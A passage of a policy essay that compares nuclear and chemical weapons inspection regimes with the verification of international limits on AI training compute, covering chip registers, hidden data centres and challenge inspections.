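| Decayed into another element, americium | 29 kg |
| Stuck to the metal casings of the used fuel | 12 kg |
| Still unexplained | 59 kg |

The ministry blamed a computational error and ruled out theft or loss, according to The Japan Times' *Tokai plutonium removal figures revised* (2003). The IAEA had arranged in 1996 to take random samples from the waste tanks. UN News' *Nuclear material in Japan incorrectly measured in past, IAEA confirms* reports that the IAEA's director-general remained confident that nobody had diverted material.

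That is probably right, but the remaining 59 kg still amounts to seven significant quantities. It is also less than 1% of the 6.9 tonnes the plant had extracted, which is about what one would expect from measurement error alone. The inquiry reduced the discrepancy to a size that no longer looked suspicious, and accounting can rarely do more at a plant like Tokai. Kuperman and colleagues doubt that it achieved even this, because they don't see how Japan could derive such exact figures from waste that is so hard to measure.

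A factory on the same site, which made reactor fuel from plutonium, had even worse problems accounting for its material. By 1994 its material unaccounted for (MUF) had reached about 69 kg, apparently because powder was collecting in the sealed boxes where staff handled it. The IAEA wanted the operator to cut the boxes open and measure the powder, but the operator refused. Then the Nuclear Control Institute, a pressure group in Washington, made the discrepancy public. The operator agreed to shut down the factory, spent $100 million on cleaning and new equipment, and announced in November 1996 that the MUF was below 10 kg. This favours an inspector that works in the open, since publicity led the operator to act after the agency's request had failed.

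### What an AI inspector would count

A finished AI model is a file with no physical weight, and anyone who has it can copy it in minutes, so counting models would be hopeless. It is easier to check the number of chips and the training compute, which is the amount of computation used to train a model. Developers measure training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic.

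*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out the most detailed scheme for counting both. The researchers work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which regards superintelligence built with current methods as a threat to human survival. Their draft treaty, published in November 2025, would create a coalition led by the United States and China. The researchers would rather limit what an AI system can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so they use training compute as a proxy.

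The draft bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in late 2024, already exceeded this limit, using about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. The draft also bans more than 10^23 FLOP of further training on an existing model, because many powerful models are already public and cannot be withdrawn. For runs between 10^22 FLOP and these limits, a developer must submit its code and data in advance, use only approved methods, and wait for written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Runs below 10^22 FLOP are unrestricted.

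The draft also controls where chips are kept, so that these limits can be checked. Its unit of computing power is the H100, an Nvidia chip that can perform 989 trillion operations a second. Any group of connected chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility. Each country would have 120 days to gather its chips there and submit a register of them, which it would then update at least every 90 days. Moving chips would require 14 days' notice and the approval of the coalition's technical staff. A broken chip would stay on the register until the coalition had certified its destruction. If a country spread its chips over too many sites to monitor, the coalition could tell it to use fewer sites.

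The limit of 16 chips follows from the limits on training. Sixteen H100s running at full speed perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second. At that rate, an illegal training run on undeclared hardware would take about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP.

| Number of H100s | Time to reach 10^22 FLOP | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 12 days |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours |
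| 100,000 | less than 2 minutes | 3 hours |

These times assume full speed, and real training runs might take twice as long or more. The top row still shows a weakness in the draft. Sixteen chips in an office that nobody has to declare could perform the forbidden 10^23 FLOP of extra training on an existing model in about 73 days, or five months at half speed.

The bottom row shows how short the time for detection would be. The IAEA tries to detect missing plutonium within a month, but a banned run in a declared data centre with 100,000 chips could start and finish within a day. Even an inspector who came daily would be too late, so the guardian would need instruments that ran continuously inside the largest sites. The draft also gives inspectors ongoing physical access to the chips. This is far less than blanket surveillance, but much more intrusive than New START's 18 visits a year.

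Small errors would also matter as much as they do at a reprocessing plant. Over a year, 100,000 H100s can perform about 3 × 10^27 operations. If an inspector could not account for 1% of those operations, the missing 3 × 10^25 FLOP would be enough for about 30 banned training runs.

The error in counting computing power need not be as large as 1%, because a digital counter can be exact and computing leaves no residue in pipes as plutonium does. Unused computing time also cannot be stored, whereas a state can take plutonium a little at a time and stockpile it. The main difficulty is making sure that nobody has tampered with the counter, since the owner controls the building and has every opportunity to do so. Mistakes would also be harder to correct. Inspectors who find stolen plutonium can take it back, but if they find a forbidden model a week after its training ended, they cannot be sure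 that they have found every copy.

### A limit that loses its force

Eight kilograms of plutonium will be no more dangerous in ten years than they are today, unless bomb designers become much more skilful. A limit on training compute has no such stability, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation. If a model takes C operations to train today, and algorithms become g times more efficient each year, then an equally capable model will need

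C / g^t

operations after t years. The table shows what happens to a model that takes 10^25 FLOP today.

| Years from now | FLOP needed if g = 3 | FLOP needed if g = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^25 | 10^25 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.7 × 10^24 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^23 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^23 | 4.6 × 10^22 |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^23 | 7.7 × 10^21 |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10^22 | 1.3 × 10^21 |

Today such a model would exceed MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP by a factor of ten. If efficiency triples each year, the model would become legal with inspectors' permission in a little over two years. In a little over six, it would fall below the 10^22 FLOP threshold for monitoring and need no permission. If efficiency instead grows sixfold each year, those times would be about 15 months and less than four years.

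Scher and colleagues use a rate of three, which they take from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues. That study estimates that the necessary computation halves about every eight months, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from five to fourteen months. The yearly rate could therefore be anywhere from about 1.8 to 5.3, so six would be slightly above that range. Progress also comes in jumps. According to the same study, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary computation by a factor of about seven on its own. A jump like that could make a limit obsolete before anyone noticed that it was too high.

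The coalition could keep lowering its limits. Under the draft, its director-general can do this immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the United States and China both agree to keep it. The limit on undeclared chips would also have to fall. If it fell by a factor of three each year, a limit of 16 chips would drop to about five after one year, fewer than two after two years, and less than one H100 after three. Inspections would soon have to extend to ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those and think it would be wrong to try.

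They propose slowing the decay by banning research into more efficient algorithms, a step they dislike but consider necessary. The ban would rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence services to check what researchers are working on. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such work, so this would still not require watching everybody. But those people would be watched because of what they know, which is the hardest part of the draft to reconcile with a declared inspection regime.

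Scher and colleagues admit that nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system, so they set a low limit to be safe. A superintelligent guardian could probably make a closer estimate than a committee could, and revise it as algorithms improved. But an acknowledged guardian has to publish its rules, and a limit set right at the danger point would tell anyone planning a rival AI project roughly how much computing power to acquire. The guardian would do better to set its limits well below that point, even though this would burden many harmless projects.

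### Is AI the kind of thing one can count?

Dodge and Hochberg (2026) reject the whole approach in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*. They argue that arms control works by "count-and-cap", which suits weapons but not AI, a general-purpose capability like industry itself. The same model can draft a legal brief or a fraudulent email, and an inspector would find the same chips in the same racks either way. They conclude that computing hours, models and engineering talent are unsuited to inspections or ceilings. They say that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, largely wrote the section containing this argument, which they then edited. They also expect China to sign a treaty and cheat while the United States obeys it, as Germany cheated on the Treaty of Versailles.

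Something with innocent uses can still be counted. Uranium fuels power stations, and the IAEA has counted it for decades. The stronger part of the objection is that inspectors can measure how enriched a sample of uranium is, while a chip carries no trace of what it computed yesterday. This is a serious problem for a treaty that tries to regulate how people use AI, but less so for a guardian, which only needs to know whether somebody is training a rival, not whether they are writing legal briefs or fraudulent emails.

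Even that narrower question is becoming harder to answer. Developers distinguish training a model from inference, which is running a finished one. But some training methods have a model produce huge numbers of answers and then learn from the best, so much of the training consists of inference. Scher and colleagues warn that once a model can do serious harm or automate AI research just by running, controls on training will no longer be enough. The guardian would then have to examine what people were asking their models to do, which would bring it much closer to reading everyone's work.

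Dodge and Hochberg's policy is also hard to reconcile with their argument. They want strict export controls on AI chips, including chips already in circulation, and nobody can enforce such controls without some idea of how many chips there are and who has them. They do give good evidence that this is difficult. Singapore charged three men in 2025 over allegedly misrepresenting the destination of servers, and Reuters found at least eleven Chinese entities that had sought access to restricted American chips through cloud services. A customer who rents chips doesn't appear on a list of owners, so an AI regime would have to record who uses the chips as well as who owns them.

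The most direct reply to them had appeared two years earlier in Belfield's (2024) *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, which argues that the most advanced AI is easier to control than nuclear technology in one important respect. Between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each of the sensitive goods on the nuclear exporters' control list, but many steps in making AI chips depend on only one to three companies. Belfield expected that by 2030 the largest training run might use the computing power of tens of millions of H100 chips and five gigawatts of electricity, as much as a city of a million people. Such a run would be hard to hide, and only a handful of companies could pay for it.

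Belfield grants that his case would be much weaker if algorithms improved sharply or developers learned to spread training across many sites. His case also concerns the largest projects, whereas a guardian has to worry about the smallest project that could succeed. The biggest data centres can grow every year even as the computation needed for any given ability shrinks. Counting computing power would then work very well against the leading companies but progressively worse against everyone else.

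*Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) concludes that, with enough preparation, checking AI development would be no harder than the problems nuclear inspectors have already managed, but the preparation needed is substantial. Governments would need secure and affordable ways to check hardware without exposing private data. They would also have to set up an incomplete inspection system early, so that they could close its gaps quickly once they had the political will.

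### From a goal to a claim that someone can check

Inspectors cannot confirm that a data centre will never produce a superintelligence. The IAEA has the same difficulty with bombs, so it checks the narrower question of whether the nuclear material in a plant matches the plant's records. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) examines how governments could take this approach to AI by turning broad goals into concrete claims. It discusses three complementary ways of checking such claims, based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure, and cautions that the methods vary in maturity and need more testing. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI* (amodo) gives the simple example of a claim that a particular set of chips is running finished models and not training new ones.

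For a guardian, the goal "nobody is building a rival" might become several claims of this kind:

- Every group of chips above the size limit is in a declared facility.
- No training run in a declared facility has exceeded the compute limit.
- The chips rented to a given customer have only run finished models.
- The recorded work accounts for nearly all the time that the chips were switched on.

An inspector can test the last three claims at a declared site with logs, instruments and repeated calculations. She cannot settle the first there, because it concerns whether the declaration is complete. Even if all four are true, somebody might still build a rival by finding an algorithm that needs far less computation than the limit allows. The claims therefore rule out a rival only if building one takes more computation than the limit, and in AI that assumption needs regular revision.

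Some goals are much harder to turn into claims. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from Oxford, finds workable approaches for several kinds of agreement, but sees severe political obstacles to detailed rules for mobile AI devices in areas such as weapons. These obstacles limit what a treaty on military AI could achieve, but they matter less for a guardian, at least while training a rival takes a building full of chips.

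Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, tests the nuclear comparison in more detail. She goes through 24 tools that the IAEA uses and looks for an AI counterpart to each, considering how difficult it would be technically, institutionally and politically, and how soon it could start. She discusses three at length:

| IAEA tool | AI counterpart | Feasibility |
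|---|---|---|
| Database of published information | Public database of news, papers, patents, social media posts and chip shipments | High |
| Voluntary reports beyond what the rules require | Developers publish more about incidents, audits and safety tests | Medium |
| Itemised list of nuclear material | Confidential list of all the hardware in a data centre | Low |

Krawec ranks the list of hardware last, although a declared inspection regime would need it most. She considers it conceptually sound but rates it low because it needs a central body with the power to make companies report, and no such body exists. A guardian would presumably have that power, which would remove the main obstacle she identifies. Her highest-rated tool, a database of shipments, patents and building plans, scores well because independent researchers could build it without permission from any government or company.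 It would also help with the first of the four claims above, because it might point to an undeclared data centre.

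## Finding sites that were never declared

In the 1980s, IAEA inspectors visited Tuwaitha, Iraq's nuclear research centre near Baghdad, about twice a year. They compared the reactor fuel there with Iraq's records, which were correct, and found nothing missing. But Iraq was also trying to make bomb material in buildings it had never declared, some of them on the same site. The inspectors had no right to enter those buildings, since their routine visits covered only the agreed points where Iraq kept its declared material.

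A bomb needs uranium rich in uranium-235, which makes up only 0.7% of natural uranium. Raising that share is called enrichment. Among other methods, Iraq used calutrons, machines in which a strong magnet bends a beam of uranium so that the lighter atoms land in a separate collector. The United States had used calutrons during the Second World War and then dropped them as too expensive, so few foreign analysts were looking for them.

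The programme came to light because Iraq lost the Gulf War of 1991. The UN Security Council then ordered Iraq to declare its weapons programmes and to let inspectors go wherever they wished. Iraq's first declarations left out the calutrons. An Iraqi defector described the programme to American officials, and American intelligence tracked the equipment as Iraq moved it around the country. In June, inspectors caught up with a convoy near Fallujah. Iraqi soldiers fired over the inspectors' heads, but the inspectors photographed the trucks, and in July Iraq admitted to the programme.

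Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, cites experts on why the original safeguards left such a large gap. They say the negotiators of around 1970 thought that no state would accept inspectors who could go anywhere, and that most states could not build a complete secret fuel cycle anyway. The negotiators also knew of no good method for finding hidden plants, and they expected national intelligence agencies to find and report them. Baker notes that the experts offer little evidence for these explanations. But if the negotiators did count on intelligence agencies, the case of Iraq showed that they were wrong to do so.

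Mayhew and colleagues recall that a board of American consultants had already concluded in 1946 that inspections would be an inadequate safeguard if governments otherwise remained free to exploit atomic energy as they liked.

### What the IAEA changed

The agency first began to use powers that it already had. It demanded the designs of new plants earlier and took samples from surfaces inside them. Then, in 1997, its board approved the model for the Additional Protocol, which each state has to ratify separately. A state that has done so must report several things besides its nuclear material:

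- the other buildings on the site of a nuclear plant
- uranium mines and certain waste facilities
- nuclear research that uses no nuclear material
- factories that make equipment such as centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that most countries now use for enrichment
- nuclear facilities that have closed

Under these rules, Iraq would have had to account for the buildings at Tuwaitha that inspectors used to walk past. The longer list helps even when a state lies, because leaving out a centrifuge workshop is itself suspicious under the protocol. A state with peaceful plans has no obvious reason to hide one. An inspector who heard about such a workshop under the old rules learned little, since the state could leave it out without breaking any promise.

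Inspectors can visit the listed places at 24 hours' notice, a right known as complementary access. This right also extends, with tighter limits, to any other location in the country. At those other locations, inspectors must first take environmental samples, and may look around and use radiation detectors only if the samples do not settle the question. A state that cannot let them in must try to satisfy them some other way, for example at a neighbouring location. Baker reports that negotiators added these limits because governments worried about intrusion and about what their own constitutions allowed.

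Inspectors usually take an environmental sample by wiping a cotton cloth across a surface. Enrichment work sheds microscopic uranium particles, which settle on floors and ledges and can survive a thorough cleaning. A laboratory picks out single particles and measures the proportion of uranium-235 in each. If a plant has declared enrichment to 5%, a particle at 20% needs an explanation. In 2003, Iran kept inspectors from sampling Kalaye Electric, a workshop in Tehran, until it had refurbished the premises. The samples still contained highly enriched uranium. Iran said the particles had come in on imported centrifuge parts, and the IAEA later found this plausible for most of them. Environmental samples can expose a false declaration from microscopic traces, but they may not show who enriched the uranium, and inspectors first need to be directed to the right building.

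The agency also studies commercial satellite images, trade data and published research, and combines everything into a yearly judgement on the state as a whole. If a state has the protocol in force, the IAEA can conclude that it has found no indication of undeclared nuclear material or activities there. It does not draw that conclusion about other states. The evaluation is slow. According to Baker, as of its report for 2021 the agency had still not finished it for 60 of the 132 states with the protocol.

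Baker divides the search for undeclared sites into two stages. The first is to find a reason to suspect a place, using methods that can be applied widely even if they raise many false alarms. In the second, inspectors confirm or dismiss the suspicion with slower, more reliable methods. The protocol greatly improved the second stage. For the first, Baker concludes that the IAEA still relies mainly on voluntary tips from national intelligence agencies, and that nothing seems able to replace them. Intelligence agencies need the inspectors too, since other governments have little reason to believe an accusation from a rival's spies until a neutral body has checked it.

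### Who found Natanz, Fordow and Al Kibar

In August 2002, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exiled opposition group, told a press conference in Washington that Iran was building secret nuclear facilities at Natanz and Arak. Natanz turned out to be a large, partly underground enrichment plant. *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (Wasil, 2024) credits "Iranian whistleblowers" with exposing the programme. This is consistent with the press conference, but the group's source remains unclear, and foreign intelligence agencies may well have already known about the site.

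Building Natanz in secret was not in itself a violation, because under the rules Iran had accepted at the time, it did not have to report a new plant until 180 days before bringing in nuclear material. But inspectors later established that Iran had also concealed uranium imports and enrichment experiments, which it did have to report.

Fordow is a smaller enrichment plant inside a mountain near the city of Qom, designed for about 3,000 centrifuges. Iran told the IAEA about it in a letter on 21 September 2009. Four days later, the leaders of the United States, Britain and France announced that Iran had been building it in secret, and American officials said they had been watching it for years. They believed Iran had written only because it had learned the plant had been discovered.

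Israeli intelligence identified a building at Al Kibar, in eastern Syria, as a reactor under construction, and Israeli aircraft destroyed it in September 2007, before inspectors had seen it. The United States published its evidence the following April, including photographs from inside the building. Its plain outer walls had hidden the reactor from satellites. Inspectors visited in June 2008, after Syria had cleared the ruins, and their samples contained processed uranium. In 2011, the IAEA concluded that the building had "very likely" been a reactor.

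| Site | Who found it first | What inspectors added |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq's enrichment sites, 1991 | A defector and American intelligence, after a war | Photographs, documents and measurements on the spot |
| Natanz, 2002 | An opposition group, perhaps after foreign intelligence | A first visit six months later, then evidence of hidden imports and experiments |
| Fordow, 2009 | Western intelligence | A visit the month after it became public |
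| Al Kibar, 2007 | Israeli intelligence | Samples in 2008 and a finding in 2011 |

Routine inspections found none of them. Inspectors were valuable afterwards because they turned allegations into findings that other states could accept, although this took almost four years for Al Kibar.

### A good record with few tests

Baker nevertheless finds the record encouraging, because the strongest system of each kind is not known to have missed a serious violation. For the IAEA, that system is full safeguards together with the Additional Protocol. Full safeguards alone did much worse, missing secret facilities in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria, weapons research in Yugoslavia, and purchases by South Korea.

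Baker says that safeguards have never failed completely, because no state has acquired nuclear weapons while it belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. (North Korea announced its withdrawal before it tested a bomb.) By that standard, Iraq and Syria both count in favour of the system, although bombing stopped the work in both countries. A better test for an inspectorate is whether it, or someone it could count on, discovered the secret site in time for a peaceful response. Fordow arguably passes that test, but Iraq and Al Kibar do not.

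Baker also writes that no state has tried to divert a significant quantity of material from a plant under full safeguards, but Iraq came closer than this implies. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, it began preparing to extract highly enriched uranium from its safeguarded reactor fuel between inspections, and the war interrupted the work.

The protocol has a clean record, but Baker acknowledges that it is short. Iran is the only state he knows of that pursued a weapons programme while the protocol was in operation. Following tips from other states, inspectors sampled three suspect places there and found processed uranium at all of them. But even a system that missed nine attempts in ten would have a one-in-ten chance of a perfect record after a single attempt. The detection was also late. In 2023 Baker could not say how long after the activity it had come, but in 2025 the IAEA concluded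 that the places had belonged to a secret programme that ran until the early 2000s, so the samples revealed much of the work some fifteen years afterwards.

States can also avoid the test by not applying the protocol. Syria never brought it into force, and Iran applied it voluntarily only from late 2003 to early 2006. Satellite images later showed construction at Fordow between 2002 and 2004 and again from 2006, so it is hard to say whether the protocol missed the site or discouraged Iran from continuing. Deterring Iran would count as a success, but the timing of the pause may also have been luck.

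Baker argues that few successful bomb programmes can have stayed secret, because states want the prestige and deterrence that come from announcing them, and because new governments often reveal what old ones hid. This reasoning is weaker for a rival AI project, whose owner might gain most by using the system quietly. There is also less time to find an AI project, since a training run may take a few months. Iraq worked for about a decade without producing a bomb, so others had a chance to intervene despite the IAEA's failures.

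### What would reveal a hidden data centre

Searchers have to find the machines themselves, because computing leaves no particles for a cloth to pick up. Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, and removing that heat from a large building takes conspicuous equipment. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how these signs fade as a cluster gets smaller. It measures cluster size in H100s, as the MIRI draft treaty does.

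The last column of this table estimates how much computation each cluster could do in six months at 40% of full speed.

| H100s | Electricity | Visible cooling | FLOP in six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, on a building of about 2,000 square metres | 6 × 10^25 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, like those of a hotel or hospital | 6 × 10^24 |
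| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units beside a 12-metre container | 6 × 10^23 |

The 10,000-chip building stands out because it has far more cooling than a building its size would normally need. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, but only 3% of smaller ones do. Koopmanschap and Barten also cite a program that Joshua Clymer wrote to pick out data centres in satellite images. It found every one above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below that size. They therefore estimate that data centres can be reliably detected down to roughly 10,000 H100s, if the owner makes no effort to hide them. They admit that this figure comes from a single public analysis, and that intelligence agencies may do better.

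Even the smallest cluster in the table could reach the MIRI draft's limit for a new model in about ten months, and its limit for further training of an existing model in about one month. In six months, the 10,000-chip cluster could do about 20 times the computation used to train DeepSeek-V3. A regime with limits as low as MIRI's would therefore forbid projects that nobody can yet detect from outside.

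The same difficulty arises with electricity records. A data centre draws power at a nearly constant rate, unlike an office, but so do cryptocurrency mines, cold stores and some factories. A 2023 estimate by Pilz and Heim put the number of data centres above 10 MW at 335 to 1,325 worldwide, so an inspector could check every one. There are 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW, among millions of ordinary businesses with similar demand. *Verification for International AI Governance* suggests comparing a state's declarations with data about its power grid to reveal missing data centres. But a state would be reluctant to hand over a detailed grid map, because an enemy could use it to choose targets.

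An owner could also avoid the grid. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 100,000 H100s need about 130 MW, and point out that some aircraft carriers have reactors of comparable output. They add that each year chips do about 1.6 times as much work per watt as the year before. At that rate, the same computation would need about 32 MW after three years.

If an owner tries to hide a site, the best chance of detecting it may come during construction. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that a finished data centre on the seabed could perhaps escape detection completely, but that satellite monitoring of shipyards and cable-laying vessels would probably reveal its construction or repair. A data centre disguised as a factory would be much easier to build in secret, because lorries could deliver the equipment in ordinary shipments and nobody would wonder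 why staff came and went. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that searchers cannot rule out clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s if the owner takes trouble to conceal them.

Sales records are another way to find undeclared sites. Epoch AI, a research organisation, maps large AI data centres from satellite images and building permits. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it has located facilities that hold 15% of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips. Tracing chips to an owner is easier, and Epoch had done so for 15.7 million. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the other 4.5 million, which would leave about a million unaccounted for, enough for ten clusters of 100,000 chips. In 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch concedes that it will miss some obscure sites, and that data centres below 100 MW could together hold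 a significant amount of computing power.

People may give away what machines do not. Suppose that each person who knows about a secret site has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. With m people, the chance of at least one report is

1 − 0.99^m

or 63% for 100 people and about 10% for ten. The true chance for each person could be far higher or lower, depending on how the owner picks and pays them. But a smaller site needs fewer people, so this sign fades at the same time as the heat.

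Dispersed training would make the search harder still. *Verification for International AI Governance* assumes that developers will learn to spread a run over many small sites with little loss of efficiency, so that its proposals will still work if they do. Ten sites with 1,000 chips each might look like ten hotels. The sites would have to exchange data during training, and investigators could look for that traffic, but an owner could encrypt it and pass it off as other business. Practitioners interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026) were not optimistic. One security engineer described years of attempts to flag unusual server behaviour automatically and said "we never really succeeded at that". Another expert said that as few as eight to sixteen chips could run some highly capable models, so no satellite could detect an illegal copy of a finished model running on so few.

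*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) reaches a similar judgement about national technical means in general. They can detect large facilities and unusual patterns in energy use, hardware imports and payments, but they are weak against someone determined to hide.

### Six layers of verification

No single method looks reliable enough, so Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, propose six that could back one another up:

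1. Security features inside AI chips keep a record of what each chip has done.
2. Devices on the network cables between chips intercept the data and compare it with the declared work.
3. Sensors measure power use and similar signals, to check that the declared work accounts for all the computing.
4. Whistleblower programmes encourage and protect staff who report violations.
5. Investigators interview staff and look for inconsistencies.
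6. National intelligence agencies spy on the suspected party.

Baker and colleagues want each layer to give its own assurance of compliance, including that nobody has hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips. The first three layers seem much better suited to known sites. A network device can't monitor cables that nobody has attached it to. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which advocates this kind of hardware, acknowledges that checks at equipped data centres would not reveal training in secret ones.

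The remaining three layers depend on people. All have precedents, and none requires new technology. But Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how effective they are, since that depends on how many accomplices a violator needs and how loyal they are. A government could also weaken all three layers at once by keeping the project to twenty trusted officers. If each layer had an even chance of missing a secret site, all three would therefore miss it more often than the one time in eight expected if they were independent. Baker and colleagues use satellite images only as a supplement, and they limit their scheme to projects that use thousands of chips for several months.

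They also point out that a cheat will choose whichever route carries the lowest risk, so an inspection regime is only about as strong as its weakest part. If inspectors have a 99% chance of detecting illegal training at a declared site and a 30% chance of finding a secret one, a well-informed cheat will build in secret and face a 30% risk of being caught. Better instruments at declared sites would not raise that risk. Yet Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for AI agreements and found that the proposals concentrated on keeping monitored chips under control and gave less attention to finding hidden ones.

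### Who does the watching?

New START inspectors could stay at listed bases because satellites and spies looked for unlisted ones. IAEA inspectors can give 24 hours' notice and start by taking samples with a piece of cloth because intelligence services in several countries look for secret plants. On this view, inspections can stay limited only because others search widely, with no treaty restricting where they look. A declared regime for AI would then be less modest than it appears, because its guardian would have to either search widely itself or depend on states to do it.

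Relying on states for intelligence has a serious drawback, because they can miss a real programme or report one that doesn't exist. They missed most of Iraq's nuclear programme before 1991. In 2002 and 2003 the American and British governments claimed that Iraq was reviving it, but IAEA inspectors found no evidence of this. The inspectors also established that documents about an Iraqi purchase of uranium from Niger were forgeries. If the inspectors and the intelligence agencies had been the same organisation, no independent body could have corrected the mistake. A guardian that both identified suspects and judged them would have the same weakness.

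Searching for large industrial sites is far narrower than watching people, and this is the best answer to the objection that the guardian would need broad surveillance. Satellite images used to find oversized cooling equipment don't show who lives nearby. Even if the guardian had to examine ten innocent buildings for each of the 1,325 data centres in the upper estimate, it would look closely at fewer than 15,000 places worldwide, in most cases only from above. The search would not require cameras in homes, and grid operators would need to report only their largest customers.

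Satellites alone would not be enough. They could not show what was inside Al Kibar, and intelligence services probably needed human sources for some of the other sites too. But spying on the officials of one suspected programme is very different from blanket surveillance, and a mandate could require the guardian to state its grounds for spying on them.

Searching for the physical signs of undeclared sites works only while a rival needs something like 10,000 chips. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, then two years from now a secret cluster of 1,000 chips could do what takes 9,000 today. The guardian would then be looking for a building with the cooling equipment of a hotel, and soon afterwards for a container with ordinary air conditioning. Greater intelligence would help it combine faint clues, but not find clues in images that contain none. To find such small sites,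 it would need the electricity records of millions of businesses or close monitoring of everyone with the relevant skills, and inspecting sites would then differ little from watching people.

Tracking chips from the factory would postpone that point. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if every new AI chip goes straight into a monitored facility, inspectors have to search for hidden ones only once, when the agreement begins. Investigators could use sales records and a temporary mandate to search for the limited stock made before a known date. After that, the guardian would mainly have to watch a handful of chip factories and their suppliers. But Koopmanschap and Barten leave consumer graphics cards out of their analysis. If a rival could make do with those, tracking new chips would not help, because millions of the cards are already in people's homes.

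## Short-notice inspection on suspicion

Inspectors who suspect a building because of a satellite image, a sales record or a defector's account still have to get inside it. The Chemical Weapons Convention has the strongest rule for this of the three regimes, because a government has no right to refuse a challenge inspection, even of an undeclared site. But the OPCW can carry one out only if another member state demands it, whereas the IAEA can ask for a special inspection on its own authority.

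### The procedure in hours

The rules are in Article IX of the convention, *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, and in Part X of its annex on verification, *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*. Both are on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site.

The accuser sends its request to the OPCW's director-general and to the Executive Council, a committee of 41 member states. The accuser must name the accused state, describe the size and type of the site, specify which rule it thinks the state has broken, and provide "all appropriate information" behind the suspicion. It can withhold the exact location until shortly before the inspectors land.

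The council then has 12 hours to stop the inspection if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. Stopping it takes three-quarters of all the members, or 31 votes, and neither the accuser nor the accused may take part. A member that abstains, or cannot get instructions from its capital in time, in effect votes for the inspection.

This table gives the latest time the rules allow for each step at an undeclared site, in hours after the inspectors arrive in the country.

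| Hour | What must have happened |
|---|---|
| −12 | The director-general has told the accused state which site the team will inspect |
| 0 | The team lands at the point of entry |
| 12 | The accused state has begun to record vehicles leaving the site |
| 24 | The accused state has accepted the accuser's perimeter or proposed another |
| 36 | The team has reached the perimeter and starts watching the exits |
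| 108 | The team has access to the site |
| 192 | The team has finished, unless the accused state agrees to an extension |

The perimeter is the line around the area that inspectors may enter. The accuser must draw it at least ten metres outside any building, and it may not cut through an existing security fence. The accused state can propose a different line, but only one that encloses the whole original area. If they still disagree 72 hours after the team reaches the site, the accused state's line is used. The accused state can therefore gain time by disputing the perimeter, but it can't put any building off limits that way.

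Up to 120 hours (five days) can pass between the notice and inspectors entering the site. The rules are much stricter for most declared facilities, where the team must reach the perimeter within 24 hours of landing and the briefing there may last no more than three hours. A state can thus keep inspectors out of an undeclared site for about three days longer than out of a declared one.

Once inside, the team has 84 hours to inspect. It must send the director-general a preliminary report within 72 hours of returning to its headquarters, and show the accused state a draft of the final report within 20 days of the inspection's end. The report covers what the inspectors found and how fully the state cooperated. The council then considers whether the state broke the convention and whether the accuser abused its right to request an inspection. If it finds abuse, it can consider making the accuser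 pay some of the costs.

### What could disappear first

A challenge inspection has no equivalent of New START's one-hour freeze on movements. Nobody has to record what leaves the site from the moment of notice until 12 hours after the team lands, which is at least 24 hours. For up to 24 hours after that, the accused state may keep the record itself. Ten lorries, each carrying ten tonnes every four hours, could remove 600 tonnes in the first day, nearly half of the about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals that Syria declared when it joined the convention.

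Once inspectors reach the perimeter, they can photograph traffic and inspect departing vehicles, though the accused state may limit what they see inside. They may not search personal cars or people on foot. They could therefore find a box of shells, which would have to leave by lorry, but not production records that a technician carried out in his coat.

Contamination is much harder to remove, as the samples from Al Kibar showed. Inspectors may immediately start sampling air, soil and waste water in a band up to 50 metres wide outside the perimeter. The five-day delay is therefore much less damaging when a weapon leaves traces in the ground than when the evidence is papers or finished munitions.

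An AI inspection with the same 12 hours' notice would fail, because a very large data centre could reach the MIRI draft's training limit in about three hours. The owner could start the forbidden run after the notice arrived, finish it, copy the model to another country and erase the logs before the inspectors landed. The inspectors would find no record of the run, though they would still find the machines, since even 10,000 H100s fill about 1,250 servers at eight chips each.

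### How managed access works

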